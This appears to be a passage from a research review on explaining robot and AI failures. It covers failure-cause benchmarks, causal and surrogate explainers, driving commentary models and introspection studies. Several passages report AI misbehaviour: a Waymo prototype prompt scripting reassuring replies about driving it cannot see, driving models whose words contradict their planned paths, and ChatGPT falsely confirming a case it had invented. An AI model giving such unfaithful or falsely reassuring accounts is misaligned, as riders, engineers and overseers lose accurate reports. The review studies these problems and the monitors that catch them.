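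Models are better at identifying the cause of a problem if software first narrows down when it happened and there is a single outside cause. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) used this approach with flying and wheeled robots. Asking a model every four seconds what might go wrong produced 30 to 40 possible hazards in a 40-second run, and fewer than 5% of them were the cause. When the system instead detected the disturbance and then asked what had caused it, the best model, o4-mini, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.96. This measure averages scores of 1 when the true cause is first in the model's list, 1/2 when it is second, and so on, so o4-mini nearly always ranked the true cause first.

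### What counts as correct in these tests

Researchers need to know what caused a failure to score an explanation of it, and the easiest way is to produce the failure themselves. Liu and colleagues inserted REFLECT's simulated failures by hand. For its real failures, a person operated the arm by remote control, imitating a robot following a plan. Navasardyan and colleagues classify RoboFAC's real failures as deliberate mistakes by a person controlling the arm. In ARMOR's simulated datasets, a script moved the robot, and software altered the script to cause failures, such as the gripper not closing.

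These methods give reliable labels for events. The pot did fall at 00:36, and an explanation that says the burner is empty because the pot fell is correct. But the experimenters chose to make it fall, so the fall has no further cause inside a policy. In the remote-control recordings, a human operator made the error. If an explainer had added that the robot misjudged its distance from the bowl, it would have blamed a policy that was not controlling the arm.

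With a learned policy, the correct answer in such a test often describes the failure without explaining its cause. "The robot did not close its gripper" is a full explanation when a script left out the closing command, but when a neural network controls the gripper, an engineer also wants to know why the network did not output that command. The answer may lie in the camera image or the training data.

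RONAR's recordings are somewhat closer to ordinary use because the robot's own navigation, detection and grasping software ran the tasks, although Wang and colleagues rearranged rooms to provoke failures. Engineers wrote the sequence of steps by hand, so the plan in the record was the one the robot followed. Three quarters of the failures in FailBench were not staged, and some came from learned policies, but its labels give only success or failure. High scores are good evidence that a system can find the event that spoiled a task, but they are not evidence about why a policy acted as it did, because none of the explanation scores above compares an explanation with the internal cause of a learned policy's error.

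The warehouse tests have another weakness, which the driving datasets share. Human annotators wrote the reference explanations, so if the video suggests the wrong cause, the annotators and the explainer may agree on it, and the explainer will receive a full score.

### The most a record can support

An explainer that has only the record cannot distinguish between two causes that leave identical records. Elementary probability therefore sets an upper limit on its accuracy.

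Let $C$ be the true cause of a failure and $R$ the record. Assume that one cause from a list is the right answer and that the explainer names one. For a particular record $r$, let $q(c \mid r)$ be the probability that it names cause $c$. (This allows for language models that vary their answers at random.) Nothing but the record carries information about the run to the explainer, so $q(c \mid r)$ stays the same whichever cause was at work. The probability of a correct explanation, given that record, is

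$$\sum_c q(c \mid r)\,P(C=c \mid R=r)\;\le\;\max_c P(C=c \mid R=r).$$

The left side is a weighted average of the probabilities of the different causes, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Averaging over all the records that might occur gives

$$\text{expected accuracy}\;\le\;\sum_r P(R=r)\,\max_c P(C=c \mid R=r).$$

So expected accuracy is at most the average probability of the most likely cause given the record. An explainer reaches this limit by always naming the most likely cause. A more capable model can get closer to the limit, but raising it requires a better record.

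In the invented doorway example, suppose the robot often stops while a person is in view. The person causes 90% of these stops and a reflection causes the other 10%, but the records look the same whichever was the cause. The best strategy is to name the person every time. The explainer is then right about every stop caused by a person and wrong about every stop caused by a reflection, for an overall accuracy of 90%. Naming the person 90% of the time and the reflection 10% of the time, at random, would lower the accuracy to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$.

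Always naming the person is the most accurate strategy, but all its errors fall on the one fault that needs repair. A person causes 90% of ordinary stops, and that share may be very different among stops that lead to an incident. If human annotators labeled the same videos, they would probably also name the person every time, and the explainer would score 100% against their labels even though its true accuracy was 90%.

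Logging the position of the supposed obstacle would raise this ceiling. Suppose the logged position lay on the glass in eight out of ten reflection cases and in none of the stops caused by people. Of every 100 stops, 8 would then have a record that points to a reflection. The other 92 would look alike, and people would have caused 90 of them. Explanations that always named the most likely cause would be right in $8 + 90 = 98$ cases out of 100.

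For an event like the dropped pot, the ceiling is close to 100%, because few other events would produce that sound and leave the gripper empty. The ceiling is probably lower for causes inside a policy. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged where the bowl was or started to close the gripper too early. A person watching can't tell which, so the paper's explainer receives signals from inside the policy.

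### A measured case

In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) worked out such a ceiling for a simulated task before they tested any diagnostic method. A two-armed robot has to open a locked door by turning a key with one hand while pushing with the other. The door opens only if the push exceeds a certain force while the key is turned. The required force varies from attempt to attempt, and no sensor measures it.

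Sometimes one hand acts late, so the push and the turn never overlap. The push may also have been too weak, but the recording doesn't show this, because the door would have stayed shut either way. Bonin and colleagues asked how well any method could separate late attempts with an adequate push from late attempts with a weak one. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the hand with the key was late, the best possible score was exactly 0.500. The pushing hand applied the same force in every such attempt at a given door, so whether the push was adequate depended entirely on the door's hidden requirement.

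The test results matched the calculation. No sensor reading scored above 0.554 on these attempts, and images from three cameras scored 0.415, while a comparison signal that included the hidden force requirement scored 1.000. The recordings therefore lacked the necessary information, and better reasoning about the video could not have supplied it. In the same recordings, the positions of both arms were enough to detect a late hand almost perfectly (1.000 for the hand with the key and 0.970 for the pushing hand), but only because the delays followed a fixed schedule. When the arms started at random times, the same method fell to about chance.

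An explainer can respond to such a limit by giving both possible causes. Bonin and colleagues compared repair strategies on 386 failed attempts, with at most two tries each. A strategy that chose a single cause and tried one correction at a time repaired 211. Another strategy checked only whether the hands had overlapped and applied the matching correction. If that failed, the robot had information that the recording could not provide, and it corrected both the timing and the force. This strategy repaired 297, as many as a strategy given the true cause. Having the true cause still saved time, with 289 repairs on the first try compared with 200.

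A model can also extract the right answer from a recording without reliably using it in its response. Bonin and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that processes images and text, two frames of each attempt and asked whether the hand with the key had been late. Across three wordings of the question, the model's answers scored from 0.468, no better than guessing, to 0.976. But a simple statistical test applied to its internal activity recovered the right answer almost every time (0.987).

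### Reading the record or remembering the task

The ceiling allows an explainer to use general knowledge, such as the fact that people cause most stops at doorways. An explainer without this knowledge would do worse. But in a familiar task, a model may rely on what usually happens even when the record shows something else.

*Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten et al., 2026) tested for this with two simple simulated tasks that researchers have used for years and that probably appear in language models' training data. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes in the ice. In Lunar Lander, it must land a spacecraft between two markers without tipping over. The researchers trained policies on both tasks by trial and error and collected 91 different failures, 47 from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander. GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 then explained each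 failure from its record. For Lunar Lander, the record listed the craft's position, speed and angle, the action taken and the reward received for each of the last 50 steps.

The models also received a disguised version of each of the 44 Lunar Lander failures. The researchers removed every mention of the task's name and reversed the order in which the prompt presented the craft's state, but kept the course of events the same. A model that works from the listed steps should do about as well as before, while one that relies on its memory of Lunar Lander should do worse.

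GPT-5 then scored all the explanations on six qualities, judging correctness by comparison with an explanation written by a person. Under disguise, correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, while their scores for the other five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence, held steady or rose. DeepSeek-R1 improved on all six. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memorized knowledge and DeepSeek-R1 working more from the data. The results for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 are worrying because their explanations became less accurate while still seeming as clear and helpful as before, so a reader would have had no warning.

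The evidence is suggestive but not strong. GPT-5 judged its own explanations along with those of its competitors, and models sometimes favor their own output. One of the researchers reviewed the judgments and found them mostly reliable, but no second person checked them. The differences were modest, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that the disguise may have been too thin to keep the models from recognizing the task. The drop may also have a less troubling explanation, which is that the models lost useful information. The name "Lunar Lander" indicates what the numbers mean and what counts as a good landing, so a model without it may make more mistakes even if it followed the steps closely all along.

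Unlike the failures in REFLECT, these came from learned policies, but the models received only states, actions and rewards. The study treats policy quality as mostly irrelevant to how well a model can explain the failures. In one Frozen Lake example, the agent stands next to a hole, its last action is "right", and in the next state it is in the hole. "It moved right into a hole" correctly explains the failure, and would be just as correct for any other policy that made the same move.

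## Explanations built on logs, causal models and approximations of the policy

Explaining why a particular Frozen Lake policy moved into a hole requires information about how that policy chooses its actions, and a recording of one run contains little of it. Some researchers fit a simple model to many runs of a policy. Others use simulation to learn which factors make a task fail, or build robots whose decision rules people can read.

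The resulting explanations support different causal claims. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts explanation methods by the three levels of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". An *association* claim is that two things tend to occur together, for example that the delivery robot usually stops when a person is nearby. An *intervention* claim is about what would happen if someone changed something, such as how often the robot would stop if the building's managers kept people out of the corridor. A *counterfactual* claim is about how a past event would have gone under different conditions. For example, if the robot stopped this morning while a person was walking past, a counterfactual claim could be about whether it would have stopped without the person. Questions about an incident are usually counterfactual, and an association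 alone can't answer them.

### A decision tree that imitates the policy

A *surrogate* is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate a policy. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses one for a simulated search-and-rescue task. An engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims, both controlled by software, move through a grid of 20 rooms. The method works with any kind of policy, including neural networks, because it needs only examples of what each agent observed and did.

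The researchers fit a decision tree to these examples. The tree is a branching series of questions about the situation that ends in an action. To explain one action, the software follows the tree's questions for that situation and converts the path into text. GPT-4 receives this text with a description of the task, sample explanations and the action, and writes an explanation, for example that the medic moved east to get closer to an unexplored room.

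Zhang and colleagues checked 30 explanations for false statements and incorrect assumptions. Ten concerned a good policy, ten a poor policy that explored every room before rescuing anyone, and ten a fixed policy that always went north. GPT-4 made significantly fewer errors when it had the tree path than when it had five random examples of the agent's behavior or no information about the behavior. For the fixed policy, it made more factual errors with the five examples than with no information. The researchers found that GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had no information.

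Two user studies measured how helpful explanations were, but not how faithful. In one, 32 people each considered ten situations and chose the more helpful of two explanations. They preferred GPT-4's explanations to ones that a template produced from the same tree paths, and they did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's. In the other study, which had five people, being able to ask follow-up questions helped mainly when the agent was behaving poorly.

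Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a path shows only the rules the agent *may* have followed. A tree can match every action and still contain the wrong rules. Suppose the lights near the invented glass door come on only when someone walks past, and the reflection appears only when the lights are on. The person and the reflection then appear together in every recorded run, so a tree that tests for a person predicts the stops just as well as a tree that tests for a reflection. If the researchers' list of features includes people but not reflections, the software can only produce the wrong tree. Leaving the lights on in an empty corridor would reveal the mistake, because the person-based tree predicts that the robot will drive on, but the robot stops.

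More runs of the same kind would not help, because two policies that act alike in all the sampled situations produce the same tree and so the same explanation. The method therefore cannot pass the source test, and a surrogate fitted to observed behavior supports only an association between situations and actions. Engineers can learn more by running the policy itself on altered inputs. Marfil and colleagues describe a scheme by Gjærum and colleagues in which the surrogate is used only to generate a changed situation to test. The original controller then computes what it would do in that situation, and this output is the evidence for the explanation.

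A surrogate can also mislead by leaving things out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in another room. GPT-4 answered that either the observation did not include the victim or the medic had failed to consider the victim, which could be a flaw in its decision-making. Its only evidence was that the tree path did not mention the victim. The prompt had encouraged this inference by suggesting that information missing from the path might not matter to the agent. But a small tree omits many things, including some that the policy may use, so an engineer who acted on this answer might look for a fault that the policy does not have.

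### A model of what makes a task fail

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, modeled the task instead of the policy. In one of their two tasks, a robot has to place one five-centimeter cube on top of another. They simulated 20,000 attempts, randomly varying how far off-center the robot released the upper cube, how high above the lower one, and what colors the cubes were, and recorded whether the cube stayed on top. Random choice allows a causal conclusion, as in a medical trial. Only chance set the drop height, so no hidden factor could have influenced both it and the outcome.

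From these attempts, the software learned a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a diagram of which factors influence which and a table giving the probability of success for each combination of factors. The network correctly included the offsets and the drop height as influences on success and left out the colors. Many algorithms for learning such diagrams can't treat a continuous quantity, such as height, as a cause of a yes-or-no outcome, so the researchers first divided each offset into five ranges and the height into seven.

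After a failure, the software searches for the most similar setup that would probably have worked. It changes one setting at a time, then tries combinations, and stops at the first setup with a predicted success rate above 80%. In one example, the robot released the upper cube 1.5 cm too far to the right and from a height of 5 cm. The model predicts a 58% chance of success for this setup. Lowering the release height from the 4.5–5.9 cm range to the 3.2–4.5 cm range raises the chance to 91%, so the explanation is "The upper cube was stacked too high."

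Moving the cube closer to the center would also have prevented the failure. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro point out that both explanations are correct and that the search order determines which one the user gets. An operator told only that the cube was too high will not learn that it was also off-center.

The model also predicts that the original setup would succeed more often than it fails, so something else must have contributed to this failure. Of 100 attempts, it predicts that 42 would fail at the original height and 9 at the lower height. Even if all 9 would have failed at either height, the lower release would have prevented the other 33 of the 42 failures. If the model's figures are right, a lower release would still have had at least a 79% chance (33 of 42) of preventing this failure.

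The figures are less reliable outside the simulation. In 180 trials on each of two real robots, the outcomes agreed with the model's predictions by about 70% on the researchers' measure. Real success rates started to fall at lower heights than in the simulation, at around 2 or 3.5 cm, so the suggested range of 3.2–4.5 cm might be too high for a real robot. The method also needs some human knowledge. In the other task, dropping a ball into a container, the software found four links between factors but could not determine their directions, so the researchers set them by hand.

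The explanation supports a claim about how cubes behave when a robot drops them, not about why the robot released the cube there. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro mention inaccurate sensors and motors as a source of such errors, but the network has no variable for either. The explanation would be the same if a neural policy had misjudged the position.

### Controllers with readable rules

A robot's decisions are easier to explain when people wrote the rules behind them. Many robots run on a *behavior tree*, which breaks a task down into conditions to check and actions to perform. The controller works through the tree at regular intervals, and each part returns success, failure or "running". In a *sequence*, the next part runs only if the one before it succeeded. For example, the delivery robot could check that the doorway is clear and then drive through. In a *fallback*, the next part runs only if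 the one before it failed.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that automatically builds a causal model from a robot's behaviour tree. The software needs the tree, a list of the variables that each part reads or changes, a description of how the variables affect one another, and a stored history of the run. When a user asks why the robot did A rather than B, the software restores the situation at that moment, changes one earlier value at a time and reruns the robot's own decision code to see whether B follows. If no single change produces B, it tries combinations.

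One of their examples is a robot that runs memory exercises and ends a session after a wrong answer. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. This is a counterfactual claim about one decision, and it is also a report because it depends on the rule that produced the decision. If an engineer had instead written a rule that ended the session after any wrong answer, and the logged values were the same, rerunning the code would give a different explanation. An explainer that received only the log would give the same explanation under both rules.

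To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one starting value in a simulation, found the first point at which the robot behaved differently and asked for an explanation of the difference. They counted the cause as found if the changed value appeared anywhere in the explanations. The change affected behavior in 687 of 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees and in 196 of 200 with a larger tree for the memory exercise, and the software found the cause in all of these cases.

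Two language models received the same information as text and found the cause in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. They also cited nonexistent variables, such as "CompletionStatus". The smaller model, phi4, did this in 188 of its 190 answers to the simpler of two prompts. Both models are small, and stronger ones might do better.

The perfect score is less surprising given that the software tested each possible cause on the same code and simulated world that had produced the behavior. The method assumes that the code and the world are free of randomness and that the description of the variables is correct. If that description omits a link between variables, the search may miss causes that act through it. The score also does not penalize long lists of explanations. For the memory exercise, the software returned almost ten explanations per question on average, and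 up to 37, so someone still has to decide which of them matter to the user.

### A separate explainer for each part of the robot

Most robots combine several kinds of software, and a method that suits one may not suit another. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave a home-assistance robot five explainers, one for each of its modules:

- For the task planner, a language model receives the user's request, the plan and the status of each step.
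- For navigation, a language model receives the filtered navigation logs.
- For asking people for help, the explainer adapts the counterfactual search for behavior trees.
- For speech, a template reports the only error it covers, which is running out of time during a long utterance.
- For recommending pizzas, a method called LIME ranks the ingredients by their importance to the recommendation.

A selector chooses one explainer for each question. If a step failed or the plan was invalid, it picks the explainer for the module concerned. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

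The researchers compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the results. The other gave a single language model all the information that HEXAR used. The researchers staged 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person who refused to help. With variations in the task and the question, this gave 180 explanations for each method. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced them.

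| Method | Included the root cause | Included a false statement | Root cause and nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| One language model with all the information | 73% | 28% | 66% |

The merged explanations usually included the right cause, but often added a wrong one. In one situation, the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR and the merged version both gave this cause, but the merged version also said the robot's plan was wrong because it had not gone to the kitchen first for the coffee. Love and colleagues attribute such additions mainly to the planner's explainer, which reported problems that did not exist. HEXAR avoided them by not running that explainer when the fault was elsewhere, and its selector chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases. The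 test used one robot with five modules, and more complex faults could involve several modules at once.

### Turning a log into fluent text

Even when the recorded causes are correct, a language model can change them when rewriting them for readability. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a robot for retirement homes that keeps a *causal log*. Whenever the behavior tree changes the robot's action, the software adds a row with the time, the event and the conditions that triggered it. Links to earlier rows show what led to each condition. A dictionary converts the row into plain sentences, and a small language model, Llama 3.1, rewrites them to suit the question and the person asking.

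In one example, a relative asks why her father, Alberto, chose from the menu that day. The plain version gives these conditions: the robot had ended a therapy session, its camera had recognized Alberto, he had no therapy scheduled or had just completed a session, and he had not ordered food. The rewritten version gives the reason as "I finished his therapy session and saw that he had not eaten yet". All 30 participants preferred this version to three others.

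But the log recorded only that Alberto had not ordered, not whether he had eaten. The rewritten version also leaves out the face recognition, so if the camera had mistaken another resident for Alberto, the relative would have no reason to suspect it. Another version, written for a technician, states that Alberto had no therapy scheduled that day, although the robot had just ended a session. The paper presents the method as preserving causal and factual accuracy because the facts come from the log, but these examples show that the last step can alter those facts.

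Information can also disappear when a language model shortens the text. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that helps a person inspect the metal cases of computer drives. The system stores facts about each run in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions. The rules compare runs by duration, number of tasks and cost, and classify each run as typical or atypical. At the highest level of detail, comparisons of two runs averaged 1,789 words, which a language model cut to 132.

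In an example from Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, the first shortened version still said that Plan X was typical and Plan Y atypical. When the user asked for something shorter, the next version kept the label for Plan X but dropped the one for Plan Y. To check that the meaning had survived, they measured the word overlap between the short and long versions, which averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 out of 1. This measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is faster than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is faster than Plan X" would get a perfect score.

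A template avoids these errors because its wording is fixed. Its text is often clumsy, but people don't always prefer fluent explanations. Love and colleagues' paper on behavior trees cites a user study in which people found templated explanations more understandable and trustworthy than those from a language model. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that explanations from a language model were more helpful than templated ones. A developer who wants fluent text could use software to check that it includes every logged cause and adds no others.

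### Where the readable part ends

An explanation based on readable rules reports how the robot reached its decision only for the steps those rules cover. If the memory-exercise robot used a neural network to estimate frustration from a person's face, the rule would explain why a score of 0.8 ended the session, but not why the network produced that score. The explanation would be faithful even if the score was high only because the person was squinting at the screen.

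The retirement-home robot shows how an explainer can obscure this limit. The paper defines perception events as having an empty list of causes in the log, because they depend on conditions outside the robot's program. Yet when someone asks why the robot detected a resident named Jose, it answers that Jose was in front of the camera, the room was bright enough and his face was in the database. These are the usual conditions for recognizing a face, so the robot would give the same answer if its software had mistaken someone else for Jose.

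In HEXAR's tests, the researchers inserted faulty plans by hand and counted an explanation as correct if it identified the missing or invalid step. The tests therefore didn't show whether HEXAR could explain why a planner had left a step out, which an engineer would also want to know in ordinary use. LIME explains the pizza recommender, a trained classifier, through an approximation that can misstate the reasons for its recommendations, as Zhang and colleagues' decision tree can for the policy it approximates.

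In the drive-inspection task, "cost" was the number of cases that the robot's learned vision model left to the person because its confidence was too low. If a plan had a cost of 3, the ontology contained no reason for the low confidence in those three cases. The cause may have been outside the robot, because the researchers varied how much confidence the model needed to decide alone. A comparison of two runs could correctly state that one had a higher cost without mentioning that someone had changed this setting.

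Engineers can learn less from these methods as more of a robot's behavior comes from one neural network. If a single VLA turns camera images directly into movements, they can still log its inputs and outputs, but they have no written rule connecting the two that they could rerun.

### Testing what an explainer knows about the task

All the language models in these systems also draw on real or apparent knowledge of the task. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested this knowledge with *probabilistic model checking* instead of human judges. In this method, software examines every state that a small simulated world can reach and computes the exact probability of an outcome, such as reaching a goal.

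One of their sample questions places an agent at position (1,3) in a five-by-five grid, next to a trap at (2,3), with an exit at (4,4). The language model must rank the moves up, down, left and right from best to worst. For each move, the model checker computes the probability of reaching the exit if the agent makes that move now and the best moves afterwards. The grading software compares the two rankings. Suppose the probabilities were 0.9 for two of the moves, 0.6 for a third and 0 for the move into the trap. A correct ranking could list the first two in either order but would have to put the move into the trap last. Other questions concern the best or worst move, or whether the goal is still within reach.

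Gross and Spieker used seven environments, including Frozen Lake, a river-crossing puzzle, a delivery task and the control of a dam, and concentrated on questions they expected to be hard. On these questions, Qwen3.5 answered 85% correctly, Gemma 4 31B 70% and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 43%, while random guessing scored 51%. On questions about randomly chosen states, Gemma 3 1B scored 55% and random guessing 54%.

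Scores varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on a job-scheduling task. The puzzle is a classic, so the model may have learned its solution in training. Gross and Spieker argue that such results indicate how far to trust the same models where nobody can compute the exact answers, but caution that the findings may not hold for larger tasks.

They treat passing as necessary for faithful explanations, because explanations of an agent's choices combine facts of this kind. A model that is wrong about which move is safest cannot correctly explain that the agent chose a move because it was the safest. But passing isn't sufficient, because the questions are about the best possible behavior, not the policy that acted. Zhang and colleagues' fixed policy, for example, always went north. If north happened to be the best move because it was the quickest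 way to a victim, a model with perfect knowledge of the grid might explain that the agent went north for that reason, but the agent would have gone north anyway.

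## Asking the robot afterwards why it acted

Many people will ask the robot why it acted instead of reading its logs. A separate model may answer, or the network that chose the action may answer in a new call after the action is over. In some recent driving systems, the network writes commentary while it drives. The person asking usually can't tell which arrangement is in use, but they differ in how much information about the decision is still available when the answer is written.

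| What writes the answer | What the answer can draw on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model | General knowledge and whatever data its developers pass to it | The policy's internal computation |
| The policy's own network, in a later call | The same weights, plus any images, actions and text in the new prompt | Usually the intermediate values behind the action |
| The policy's own network, while acting | The same weights, the same images and at least some of the intermediate values | Any guarantee that the words depend on those values |

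A network's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they are the same in every call. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes from each input to produce an output, and the software normally discards them. In the invented glass door example, the difference between stopping for a reflection and stopping for a person was in the activations. Engineers can recover them by storing the exact input and running the network on it again, provided the computation involves no randomness. But if the later prompt contains only the supervisor's question and the current camera image, the network has little more information about why the robot stopped than a separate model would.

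### A cabin assistant without driving data

Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a version of Google's Gemini for riders in the company's driverless Ojai taxis. 9to5Google (2026) covered the announcement on July 29, and the assistant was in the vehicles by August 19, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). Riders can use it to set the temperature, learn about a monument or ask the car to pull over. It runs separately from Waymo's driving system, the Waymo Driver, and has no access to real-time driving data.

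If a rider asks why the car just braked, the assistant has no information about the decision to draw on. It could guess from the usual reasons cars brake, but its guess would be the same whatever the cause was.

Waymo instructed an earlier prototype, its Gemini assistant, not to explain, confirm, deny or speculate about the car's driving or any incident. The assistant was to give a general statement about safety instead, such as "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority," and direct complaints to Waymo's app. Wong published these instructions, more than 1,200 lines found in the app's code, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. Dataconomy (2025) dates the discovery to December 24, 2025.

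The released assistant may follow different rules from the prototype. When the prototype became public, a Waymo spokesperson said some of its features might never reach riders. The released version accepts a spoken request to pull over, whereas the prototype had to direct riders to a button on the screen. Waymo's announcement doesn't cover how the assistant responds to questions about driving.

An assistant with no driving data is right to decline to say why the car acted. Riders would probably take its guess as the car's own account. If the car had braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and the assistant blamed a pedestrian, the rider might see no reason to report a fault. The guess could also appear later in a complaint or lawsuit as the company's explanation.

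But this doesn't help a rider whose car has just braked hard work out whether something went wrong. The prototype's scripted replies also reassured riders, in addition to declining to answer. If a nervous rider said "That seems close", the sample reply was that the Waymo Driver "sees all around the vehicle" and is designed to keep a safe distance. The rider would hear this even if the system had failed to detect the object. It would be more honest for the assistant to say that it has no driving data and that the rider can report the event in the app. Wong's document also lists a three-dimensional view of the car's surroundings on the cabin screen, which might show a rider whether the car had detected anything ahead.

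### Wayve's two commentators

The British company Wayve has built one driving commentator that is separate from the controller and another that is part of it. It presented the separate one, LINGO-1, in *Robot car talk* in 2023. Unlike Waymo's assistant, LINGO-1 received information about the driving scene, but it was "open-loop", meaning that its output didn't control the car. Wayve nevertheless said that LINGO-1 could explain what had affected "its driving decisions", although it could only comment on the decisions of another system or a human driver. The Decoder reported that LINGO-1 could give wrong answers and that building it into the car's control loop remained a technical challenge.

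LINGO-2 followed in 2024. Automotive World describes it as a vision model combined with a language model that predicts the car's path and comments on its driving decisions. Wayve presented this link between language and driving as a way to see how the model understands a scene.

The commentary can be a report if the same network produces it and the path. If the network wrongly classifies a reflection as an obstacle, the error can affect both the path and the sentence, even though nothing in the video would lead an onlooker to mention an obstacle. But the network may compute the path from some of its activations and the sentence from others. If training rewards the path for matching recorded driving and the words for matching recorded commentary, the network can do well at both without basing the words on whatever determined the path. Sharing a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the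 commentary is a report, and only the source test could show whether it is.

### Answers that disagree with the driving

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a driving model's words can contradict its actions. The model might say that it sees a red light while its planned path speeds up. They don't measure how often this happens. Their model, SimLingo, is a VLA that drives in a simulator, answers questions about the scene, and comments on what it is about to do and why.

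SimLingo learned its commentary from a better source than earlier driving explainers, which learned from onlookers' guesses. A rule-based program drove the simulated car to produce the training data, and the researchers generated the reasons from that program's logic. If the program slowed down for a vehicle ahead, the commentary could name that vehicle because the rules had identified it as the reason to slow down.

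But those reasons explain the program's driving, not SimLingo's. The program got information directly from the simulator, while SimLingo has to learn similar behavior from camera images. It might learn to brake in response to something that often appears with a slow vehicle, such as a junction, and still name the vehicle as the reason. Its commentary scored 78.9 for agreement with the reference texts, compared with 15.0 for a general model of the same size without this training. The score is good evidence that SimLingo learned to give the program's reasons, but not that SimLingo acts on them.

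SimLingo also drives about equally well without language. A version trained only to drive scored 84.67 on a standard driving test, and one that also learned commentary and question answering scored 84.41. The full model normally writes its commentary just before it outputs a path. With the commentary switched off, its score fell from 85.07 to 84.41, a difference that Renz and colleagues don't consider statistically significant. Good driving is therefore not evidence that the words contributed to it, although they could have affected individual decisions without changing the average much.

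The researchers made SimLingo's planned path depend on language. They trained it on many different instructions for the same scene, including speeding up, changing lanes and even driving into an object, and had it plan these maneuvers without carrying them out. The share of instructions it followed rose from under 30% to about 73%. This shows that words can change the path, but an explanation is a report only if whatever changes the path also changes the words. A robot could follow every instruction correctly and still give the wrong reasons for what it does without instructions.

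Software can catch the most obvious disagreements. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes monitors that compare the maneuver a driving VLA describes with the path it outputs. Such a monitor could flag a model that describes stopping for a red light while planning to accelerate. It would not flag the doorway story, because "I am stopping for the person" matches a path that stops.

### Sarkar's argument

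Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model only predicts more words, in the same way it produced the answer. A genuine explanation of how it produced the answer would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. In Sarkar's view, requesting the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this.

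Sarkar considers even "rationalisation" too generous a word, because it implies some self-examination. He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. One of his examples is a lawyer who tried to check a court case ChatGPT had cited by asking ChatGPT itself whether the case was real. ChatGPT had made the case up, but it answered that the case was real and that legal databases contained it.

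Sarkar suggests that when users ask for an explanation, the system should state that it can't explain its own behavior and then offer arguments for and against its answer. At the glass door, the robot could answer that it can't explain why it stopped, but that a person was nearby and the glass was reflecting light. A technician could then check both.

The argument shows that an explanation deserves no extra trust just because it comes from the model that acted. The stronger claim in the title depends on the condition about access, which may not always hold. In most language models, each new word can draw on activations computed for the earlier text, so information about how the model reached its answer may still be available while the earlier exchange is in the prompt. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", planting a concept in the earlier activations changed the model's later account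 of whether it had meant to write the word, which suggests that models sometimes use this information.

When someone asks a robot policy why it acted, it may no longer have all the information it acted on. A driving policy, for example, replaces its camera images several times a second, so a minute later its input may no longer include images from the moment in question.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

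The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the *privileged access hypothesis* as the idea that a model can use internal information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behavior. One way to test it is to compare a model's statements about itself with statements about it from a second model that has the same outside information, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared people with observers.

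*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the best-known positive result on introspection, an experiment by Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior more accurately than the second did. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two models may differ in their training or in what they learn easily, which could produce the same gap without introspection.

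That paper tried to remove this difference by comparing models with nearly identical knowledge. It asked them for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Newer results are also evidence against privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about their own behavior, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Training made each model much more accurate about itself, but the other model became just as accurate about it. If the same is true of robots, training a policy to explain itself could make its explanations more accurate, but no more accurate than those of an outside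 model with similar training.

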